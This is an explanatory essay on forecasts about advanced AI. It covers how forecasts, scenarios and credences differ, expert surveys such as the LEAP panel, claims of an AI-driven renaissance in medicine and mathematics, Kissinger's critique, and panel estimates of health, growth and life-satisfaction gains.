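# Predictions about advanced AI: renaissance, manipulation, threat to civilisation and extinction

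## What a prediction about advanced AI asserts

Predictions about advanced AI concern what will happen to people once machines match or outdo them at most intellectual work. AI researchers, company leaders, economists, professional forecasters and members of the public make such predictions, which range from the end of disease to human extinction. Much of their disagreement is real, but some arises because they are making different kinds of statement or giving numbers for different events.

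In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, said that AI might one day help people cure all disease. No event could show him to have been wrong, because he said only that AI might help and gave no date. In the same year the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores forecasts, asked a panel of experts the narrower question of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had by then solved only one. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). This forecast can be scored because it gives a probability for a defined event by a set date.

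### Forecasts, scenarios, warnings and hopes

A forecast is a probability for an event that someone can later check. The Millennium Prize figure is one.

A scenario describes how things could go in enough detail to plan around, and its author need not think it likely. CFG, a European think tank that writes scenarios about advanced AI, calls its own "not predictive" and offers them as plausible paths, marking the decision points. Detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening.

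People issue warnings to get others to act. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, has said that AI will eliminate jobs and that people should stop sticking their heads in the sand. A warning is hard to score afterwards, because if people heed it, the harm may never happen. A hope describes an outcome worth aiming for. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world a "dream scenario", which doesn't commit him to a view of how likely it is.

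Real statements often mix these kinds. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amodei has also suggested AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. His suggestion has a range and a deadline, like a forecast, but "could" is compatible with any probability above zero.

### The outcomes, from best to worst

The best predicted outcome is flourishing, a lasting rise in knowledge, health and wealth with few precedents in history. Ordinary benefit is more modest, with AI doing for this century roughly what electricity did for the last. The next outcome is manipulation and dependence. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, and dependence means relying on AI systems for judgement or company in a way that harms the user. A global catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die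 within five years. In permanent disempowerment, humans survive but never regain control over their collective future. Extinction is the death of all humans.

This order ranks outcomes by severity, not likelihood, and one step in it is open to dispute. A catastrophe that killed a billion people would cause far more immediate suffering than a painless loss of control, but the survivors could rebuild. Disempowerment is worse only to someone who gives great weight to permanence. Writers who do so group it with extinction as "existential catastrophe", which means any permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

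Several of these outcomes can occur together. For example, AI could bring both ordinary benefit and dependence. Most experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected AI to make people better at solving problems and worse at forming meaningful relationships. Disempowered people might also be rich and healthy. Whether they would be flourishing depends on whether a good life for humanity includes running its own affairs, and optimists and pessimists sometimes disagree about this value rather than about any fact. Humanity could also flourish a century after a global catastrophe.

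Extinction rules out every other outcome once it happens, but a golden age could come first. Humans cannot be both disempowered and extinct at the same time, but disempowerment could lead to extinction. Any extinction that took less than five years would also be a global catastrophe, so nobody can consistently give sudden extinction a higher probability than global catastrophe. What a prediction asserts also depends on the cause it specifies. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists gave one probability for a catastrophe on this scale from any source and another for one that AI directly causes. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against the will of humans, could lead to some of these outcomes, possibly including extinction.

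### Credences and conditions

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability. Two well-informed people can hold different credences without either being mistaken. In informal debate, P(doom) commonly means someone's credence in an AI-caused catastrophe, often with the outcome and date left unstated. Two people may both say 10% when one means extinction by 2100 and the other means any loss of control at any time, so the matching figures do not show that they agree.

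Credences in outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility must add up to 100%, but someone who thinks a good outcome more likely than a bad one can still give some credence to a very bad one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which AI researchers divided their credence among long-run effects ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

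Grace and colleagues told the researchers to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' answers are therefore conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if HLMI exists. An unconditional forecast would also account for the chance that HLMI never exists.

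The probability of a catastrophe if AI progress is rapid can be very different from the overall probability. Someone might give rapid progress a 14% chance, and put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is not. The overall probability is then 0.14 × 20% + 0.86 × 1%, or a little under 4%. That person could truthfully give a journalist either 20% or about 4%.

A predicted date can also depend on a condition. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. Other surveys define AGI differently. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most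 panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a median date of 2050. Someone who held both views would give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5). The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the condition.

A conditional forecast is also not a claim about causes. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives an example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The economy may be more likely to do badly if the Democrats win a US election, but only because a bad economy helped them win. Similarly, a forecaster might consider catastrophe more likely if governments halt AI development, because governments would be most likely to do so after an alarming accident. That forecast would not be evidence that halting is dangerous.

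### Means and medians

Surveys usually summarize a group's answers with one number, such as the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of people. The two can differ widely when the answers are skewed.

Suppose nine people give these probabilities of extinction: 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80%. The median is 5%, and the mean is 16%, which is higher than seven of the nine answers. If the highest answer changes from 80% to 98%, the mean rises to 18% and the median stays at 5%.

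Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Both figures are correct, but the median is closer to what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean gives weight to the minority who are very worried. A writer can therefore make the risk sound smaller or larger by choosing which figure to report.

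Medians also have a defect, because the median credences in a set of scenarios may not add up to 100%. If three people are each certain of a different one of three scenarios, the median credence in each scenario is 0%, while the mean is 33%. Murphy and colleagues therefore report means for questions of this type.

A single number also doesn't show how unsure each expert is or how much the experts disagree. To separate the two, Murphy and colleagues asked panellists to estimate many quantities by giving a middle value, a low value with a 25% chance that the truth lies below it, and a high value with a 25% chance that the truth lies above it. Across those questions, uncertainty within individuals accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between them for 51%. So about half of the uncertainty would remain even if a reader knew which expert to trust.

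### Resolution and calibration

A resolution criterion is the stated test for judging a prediction true or false. The criterion for the Millennium Prize question requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute either that AI found a solution or that humans found one and testify to substantial help from AI. For the help to count as substantial, a majority of five specialists must agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and unlikely to have come about without the AI.

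The wording matters because the event has happened early. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. The forecasting question still has its own procedure, which depends on the Clay Institute's reports and on how specialists judge Claude's part in the work.

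Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. About one in five of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance will happen. A single event is weak evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Well-calibrated forecasters see their 5% events happen one time in twenty, so only a run of such misses would show a fault. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. One who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

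Researchers therefore also score accuracy, and they try to do so in a way that rewards honesty. One common method, the Brier score, gives a forecaster a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and says so expects a penalty of 0.21. Stating 50% raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and stating 0% raises it to 0.30, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

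None of this works directly for predictions of extinction, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to score them. At best, people can check the same forecasters on questions that will be settled sooner and ask how far any skill they show carries over to extinction.

### Whose predictions

Published AI researchers are the largest expert group in these surveys. Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in at least one of six leading venues for AI research. These researchers know how the systems work and how past progress came about, but they have no particular training in forecasting or in the politics and economics that will shape what the technology does.

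Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency. They are good at weighing evidence and avoiding overconfidence, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve soon. Economists know how earlier technologies spread and why growth rates rarely jump, but they have no special insight into what AI will be able to do.

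AI company leaders have seen systems that nobody outside their companies has. They also raise money and recruit staff on the strength of their predictions, which is a reason for caution, though the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds them only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months. AI safety specialists study misalignment, in which an AI system has goals or behaviour that its developers and users did not intend. They know the arguments about catastrophe best, but many entered the field because those arguments had already convinced them. Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges that forecasters from this community have done well on technical progress and worse on politics, the economy and culture.

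Most members of the public cannot say how fast AI will improve, but they know what they fear, what they would accept and how they use AI. Their answers are therefore better evidence about society's response to AI than about how AI will develop.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people five or six questions about once a month, whereas most surveys question a group only once. It began in June 2025 and will run for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons.

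The organisers invited experts whom policymakers would likely consult. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of leading AI companies were under-represented. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and found that their main results barely changed.

LEAP's best-known question concerns three descriptions of what AI can do by the end of 2030.

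| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Fast advances in fields such as solar cells, with human assistants; improvements, not revolutions | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take 5 days or less | No human freelancer does better |
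| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels fit to publish after normal editing | Novels of prize-winning quality |
| Driving | No car that can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis that go anywhere a human driver can | Off-road too, and 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home at human speed | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

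The options describe what AI systems can do rather than whether people use them, since law or habit may keep a capable system out of a workplace. An ability counts only if the system is as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that person's pay for the same time. The lowest option, "slow", still includes a good deal of progress beyond 2025, so panellists who expected AI to stall had no option that matched their view.

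The organisers asked what share of panellists would pick each description in December 2030, so that they could score the answers. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the first version of the paper presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress; the authors later corrected the wording. A predicted share of votes is not a probability, because someone could feel almost sure that progress will not be rapid and still expect a fifth of the panel to vote for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues report probabilities from a separate survey that used the same three scenarios, and the economists in it gave the rapid scenario 14% on average.

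By December 2026, AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which already exceeds the research progress that the slow scenario allows for 2030. Specialised AI forecasters also equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. By May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate.

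## The claim of a new renaissance or enlightenment

The Renaissance was a revival of art and learning in Europe from the 14th to the 16th century. The Enlightenment was a movement of the late 17th and 18th centuries whose thinkers placed reason and evidence above tradition and religious authority. People who predict that AI will bring a new renaissance or enlightenment use the terms loosely. Some mean that goods and services will become plentiful, others that scientists will make discoveries much faster, and others that people will come to know things in a new way.

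Any of these could happen without the others. Robots could make people rich by producing existing goods more cheaply. AI could prove many theorems without raising living standards. A new way of knowing could also be worse than the old one, so anyone who predicts it as good news has to explain why it would be better.

### Plenty, discovery and a new way of knowing

Hassabis has spoken of "radical abundance". Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s, and that a shortage of both had long held back human progress.

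In Freethink's *How AI could usher in The New Enlightenment*, the writer Peter Leyden bases his forecast on the years from 1680 to 1800, which he divides into three 40-year periods. Inventors developed the steam engine in the first, businessmen built factories and modern finance in the second, and revolutionaries founded democracies in the third. He compares AI, clean energy and bioengineering to the steam engine, and expects a new economic system between 2020 and 2060 and new political institutions by 2100, though he has begun to think both may come sooner. One earlier case is weak evidence for a timetable, and Leyden chose its periods in hindsight.

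The best-known prediction of faster discovery is Amodei's "compressed 21st century", from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that biologists and doctors would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says the essay describes what could happen if everything goes right.

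He has since made a bolder prediction. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, quotes a video for investors in which Amodei says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". In June 2026 he had written, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that powerful AI was likely if current trends continued for another year or two. Adding his estimate of five to ten years gives six to twelve years, so "less than a decade" falls in the faster part of that range. He made the new prediction while pitching Anthropic's shares, as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Three months earlier, he had said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered, according to Constantin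 (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*.

Hassabis makes a similar claim about medicines. Ramesh reports him saying that a new drug takes about ten years to develop and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which has produced more than 200 million predictions. He accepts that once a protein's shape is predicted, researchers must still find out whether a compound works and is safe.

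*The RenAIssance*, an essay that the World Economic Forum published as the view of its author alone, claims that AI is changing how researchers gain knowledge. It says that Newton and Leibniz taught scientists to reason from first principles, form hypotheses and test them, but AI now lets researchers search huge datasets for patterns and use what works, without "understanding everything prior to acting". The essay says there is no evidence that present methods will lead to AGI, so its renaissance, unlike Amodei's, doesn't depend on advanced AI. It also claims that AI reveals why things happen, which is harder to defend. A pattern in data can show that a treatment works, but finding out why usually takes the causal reasoning that the essay treats as too slow.

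### The argument in four premises

The hopeful predictions share an argument, which nobody quoted above sets out in full:

1. A shortage of intelligence is what limits progress.
2. AI will supply intelligence cheaply.
3. The results will spread to most people.
4. People will flourish as a result.

Predicting a burst of discovery requires only the first two premises. Predicting widespread abundance also requires the third, and predicting a renaissance that people would be glad to live through requires all four.

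### Intelligence as the limit on progress

Amodei accepts the first premise with qualifications. He asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Cells grow at their own pace, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He expects these limits to hold AI back at first and AI to find ways around many of them later, though not around the laws of physics.

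He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Because most such discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams could pursue them at once. He guesses that AI could raise the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold, which would give 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

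This history includes only the ideas that worked. During the 25 years in which people seem to have missed CRISPR's potential, it was one of many curiosities in bacteria, and a cleverer researcher might have spent years on the others. How much intelligence would have helped depends on how often hunches about such curiosities fail in the laboratory, and Amodei gives no figure for that.

The most detailed objection concerns trials in people. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo (2026) separates a drug's chance of success from the time needed to test it. About 90% of the drugs that enter trials fail, and AI may well lower that rate. But however good the drug is, researchers must still recruit patients, wait for the disease to take its course and satisfy regulators.

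Teslo's test case is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and nearly 84% of final-stage (Phase 3) osteoporosis trials succeed, against about 58% across all diseases. Only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development, though companies should be rushing to develop them if poor predictions were the main obstacle. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. She adds that slow trials also hold back AI, which needs data from human trials to design better drugs.

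Amodei replies that drugs with large effects need smaller trials. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a trial of a drug that prevents every fracture needs about a sixth as many patients as a trial of a drug that halves them. But researchers still have to wait for fractures in the untreated group, and they might wait decades for results from a drug against ageing. Amodei now concedes much of this. In his June 2026 essay he writes that without reform AI will "jam or overload" a system in which approval typically takes seven to eight years. He wants regulators to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some tests, and early biological markers in place of long-term outcomes.

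Teslo wants better markers too, but she points out that getting regulators to consider bone density as a qualified measure for osteoporosis took 12 years. The two therefore differ mainly over how quickly institutions can change. Her evidence is stronger for long-term diseases, because it includes a case where good predictions failed to bring new drugs. The first premise is more plausible for early research, where a better idea can save years of failed experiments.

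Others think Amodei expects too little. In a discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong, one participant objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a bit smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, without explaining why. Amodei writes in a footnote that AI will probably build better AI, but that the other limits will matter more by then.

### Cheap intelligence

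Sceptics about the second premise doubt that AI can do original scientific work. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, says that his company tested about 50 AI companies on a database of 10,000 compounds and that none independently produced a working drug. Ramesh reports that Leiden called the idea of AI curing 90% of diseases within seven years "complete BS".

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 answer the general doubt about AI's originality. On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that these included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, computing even a slightly better approximation than standard methods give is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz,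 2026), OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

In November, Alpöge's proof with Claude settled the Riemann hypothesis and its generalized version, which covers a wider family of functions. Three days later, Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers with n rows. Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in n. Anthropic's proof shows that this number must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. A polynomial n^k equals exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes any multiple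 of log n, so the conjecture follows. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, far more than either proof shows to be necessary.

These results are strong evidence that AI can supply original ideas. They provide little evidence about the first premise outside mathematics, because mathematicians need no cell cultures, patients or permits. Cheap intelligence should produce results first in fields without those obstacles.

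### Who benefits, and whether they flourish

Amodei is less sure of the third premise than of the first two. Yearly output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the US, and he says corruption, weak institutions and distrust of new treatments might make the gap last. He hopes about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He cites the health campaigns that wiped out smallpox and nearly wiped out polio, and the spread of mobile phones across Africa through ordinary markets. The phones are the better precedent for speed, since smallpox survived until the 1970s even though Edward Jenner began vaccinating against it in 1796.

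Within rich countries, he expects competition to lower the price of new treatments and voters to demand access. He is more worried about how wealth is distributed. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that ordinary people have political influence partly because the economy needs their work, and could lose it if AI does that work. Cheap medicine would not prevent this, since people can live long lives and still have no say in how their country is run. He favours higher taxes on those who gain most.

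The objection to the fourth premise is that people may lose skills and purpose when machines do the difficult work. Amodei replies that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He enjoys video games and cycling up mountains even though others are far better at both, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships.

Mathematicians are among the first to find out whether he is right. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as her husband, Aaronson, had known her. After OpenAI's release, their nine-year-old son taunted her that a robot had solved the problem of her career. Once a machine has proved a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it. Chess players still enjoy chess although computers beat them, because each game is new and matters mainly to the players.

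Aaronson records on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that Moshkovitz could imagine a mathematical world that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, because AI could check their ideas and help carry them out. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, describes a mix of fascination and unease among his colleagues. He wants mathematicians to decide what they want to happen in their field instead of asking what will happen to it. His proposal would keep a purpose for people already trained to judge which questions are worth asking. It is less clear how students would acquire that judgement if they no longer had to work through their own proofs.

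### What experts expected in 2023

Experts had similar doubts before any of these results. In *A New Age of Enlightenment?*, Rainie and Anderson (2024) describe how Elon University in North Carolina canvassed technologists, academics, business leaders and policy specialists from its own database between 4 October and 6 November 2023. Of the 328 who took part, 251 answered multiple-choice questions and 166 wrote about what people would gain and lose by 2040. The sample was not random, so the results don't represent experts in general.

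| Expected effect of AI by 2040 | Areas of life |
|---|---|
| More than half expected mostly benefit | Healthcare, transport, daily work tasks, shopping, the economy, the environment |
| Leaning towards benefit | Schools and universities, city life, access to accurate knowledge |
| Leaning towards harm | Relationships, jobs, criminal justice |
| More than half expected mostly harm | Privacy, wealth inequality, politics and elections, warfare, human rights, civility |

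On the whole, the experts expected AI to improve services and production but to damage how people share power and live together. Of the four premises, they more readily accepted that AI would be useful than that its results would spread fairly or make people flourish.

Rainie and Anderson sorted the written answers into five themes:

- People will have to rethink what it means to be human.
- Societies must rebuild or replace their main institutions.
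- AI could weaken people's skills and their control over their own lives.
- People who misuse AI are a bigger worry than AI that acts on its own.
- AI will bring important benefits, especially in medicine, research and education.

Most of the writers focused on losses, although many also expected large gains. Because the question asked about both gains and losses, the balance between them in the essays is weaker evidence of what the group believed than the multiple-choice answers are.

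### Kissinger's opposite reading

Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, thought that AI would end the Enlightenment. In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), he argued that printing allowed people to replace religious doctrine with knowledge they could test and reason about for themselves. AI reaches its goals by adjusting numbers to fit data, and it may be unable to explain its conclusions in terms people can follow. If people accept those conclusions because they work, they will again depend on an authority whose reasons they cannot examine.

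Kissinger's example was the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo beat the world's best players with moves that no human had thought of. People had played Go partly to learn strategies they could use elsewhere in life, but the program was built only to win. Kissinger feared that people who adopted its methods would come to care about the result and neglect the thinking behind it.

In 2023 he returned to the subject with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Their main claim, quoted in Berkowitz's *The New Human-Machine World* (2023), was that highly complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". They also wrote that AI and human reason together could discover more than human reason alone. They therefore accepted the burst of discovery but denied that it would be an enlightenment. The *RenAIssance* essayist agrees that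 AI finds answers without first principles, but welcomes the change that they fear.

Kissinger feared that AI might leave people relying on things no human understands. One objection is that people have long relied on things they could not explain. Doctors gave patients aspirin from 1899, and nobody knew how it worked until the 1970s. Most people trust physicists whose work they could never follow. But scientists eventually explained aspirin, and a layperson who trusts physicists can assume that some of them understand the physics.

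### Proofs and a drug as tests

For a short time in October 2026, mathematics looked much as he had described. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. Moshkovitz told him that the Unique Games paper read "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". It cited earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply, and she thought nobody could read it without help from AI.

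The Riemann proof is even harder to read. Reading it at ten seconds per line, eight hours every day, would take more than 16 years, based on the line count in Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Yet nobody has to take these proofs on the word of a company or a machine. Lean's checker is a fairly small program that anyone can run and inspect. Anyone checking a proof must also confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians had in mind, which is far easier than reading the proof. These checks give people a reason to believe the theorem without explaining why it is true, and mathematicians care about the explanation. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves.

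Only about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer could verify, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026). Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that a sign error led to the withdrawals. Readers are in the position Kissinger described when nobody has run a check or understood the argument.

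Understanding may also come later, and AI can help. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what one part of the Unique Games proof achieves, and it answered by combining claims scattered through the paper. By that evening she could say that the proof rests on a strange new recursive code, and she still suspected that a more natural proof existed. She was doing what Kissinger thought people might stop doing, although she had a career's worth of knowledge that most readers lack.

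Medicine checks AI's discoveries differently, through controlled trials that compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't. A trial can show that a drug works even if nobody understands how the AI chose it, much as doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain before they knew how it worked. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company reports that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial received a dose on 9 September, and says this is the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI.

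Rentosertib has got further than Leiden's experience with AI companies would suggest, but it has not yet shown that AI can find drugs that work well enough for approval. Teslo's figures put the failure rate of Phase 3 trials at about 42%, and one success or failure would be weak evidence about AI-designed drugs in general. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, which supports Teslo's point that even a promising candidate must wait for the trial.

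Kissinger's argument is strongest in politics and war, which have nothing like a proof checker or a controlled trial. A government that follows an AI system's advice in a crisis cannot rerun the crisis to see whether other advice would have been better. It would therefore need to understand the reasons for the advice before acting.

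## How large the benefits are forecast to be

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports the LEAP panel's forecasts of how health, growth and life satisfaction would change if AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. The panel made these forecasts between 16 June and 7 July 2026, after a round on catastrophes and other risks.

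### Longer lives

In 2023 about 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS or malaria. The median expert expects 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and still expects 500,000 if progress is rapid enough that AI can do years of research in days by about 2030. The difference is more than a million lives a year.

Many panellists doubted that new treatments would matter much, because poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high. Doctors can already cure most tuberculosis, and a bed net against malaria costs a few dollars. Other panellists thought AI might reduce deaths by making poor countries richer.

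US life expectancy was 79 in 2023. The median expert expects it to reach 85 by 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The rapid forecast adds 16 years over 77 years, compared with about 13 over the previous 77. The new gain would be harder to achieve because most Americans now die old, so medicine would have to delay the diseases of ageing. Many panellists expected richer Americans to gain the most. Some pointed out that the US could add years without any new science, just by catching up with Monaco and San Marino.

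### Richer but no more satisfied

Rich economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects them to grow by 5% in 2050 and sees a one-in-ten chance that growth will be at least 10%. Developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025, and the median expert expects close to 6% in 2050, about the rate they reached in the 2000s.

Poor countries would therefore catch up more slowly. If rich countries grow at 2% a year and developing countries at 4.4%, the ratio of rich to developing countries' output halves in about 30 years. At 5% and 6%, halving takes more than 70 years. Some panellists feared that AI would block the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move into more productive jobs, and that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

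Growth figures leave out much of the value people get from cheap or free services, so the panel also estimated how much US chatbot users would want to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median expert put the average at about $450 in 2026, and at $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users accounts for much of that average.

The polling company Gallup asks people around the world to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. The global average was 5.44 in 2025 and has barely moved in over a decade. Most median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI advances. Panellists noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had shifted the average much. Some thought that few people would share in the new wealth, or that AI would cause a "crisis in human purpose".

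These forecasts are compatible with a renaissance of discovery and plenty, but they count against the further claim that people will flourish as a result, if flourishing means rating one's own life more highly. Historians would call the period around 1500 in Florence a renaissance whatever the city's labourers thought of their lives. Anyone predicting a renaissance that people will be glad to live through would have to show more than faster growth and better medicine.

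The ladder also misses some real gains. People whose idea of the best possible life improves as fast as their own life will stay on the same rung. The average doesn't reflect how long people live, though 95 years on rung seven are better than 79. Differences in wealth between countries do seem to matter, as the US scored 6.72 in 2024. The flat forecast is therefore partly a forecast that the wealth AI creates will reach most of the world late or not at all.

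### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked five groups about the future of the US economy: 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete. The table combines the industry and policy groups as "AI experts" and gives median forecasts of yearly growth in 2045–2049 and of labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) in 2050.

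| | Growth, overall forecast | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation, overall forecast | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Growth averaged 2.4% in the five years to 2025, so the economists' overall forecast is close to the recent rate, even though they gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance. They explained that electricity, cars and personal computers had all taken decades to raise productivity, and that an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips would hold growth back. Their forecast is still more hopeful than the two official forecasts available for the late 2040s, which are 1.3% and 1.6%.

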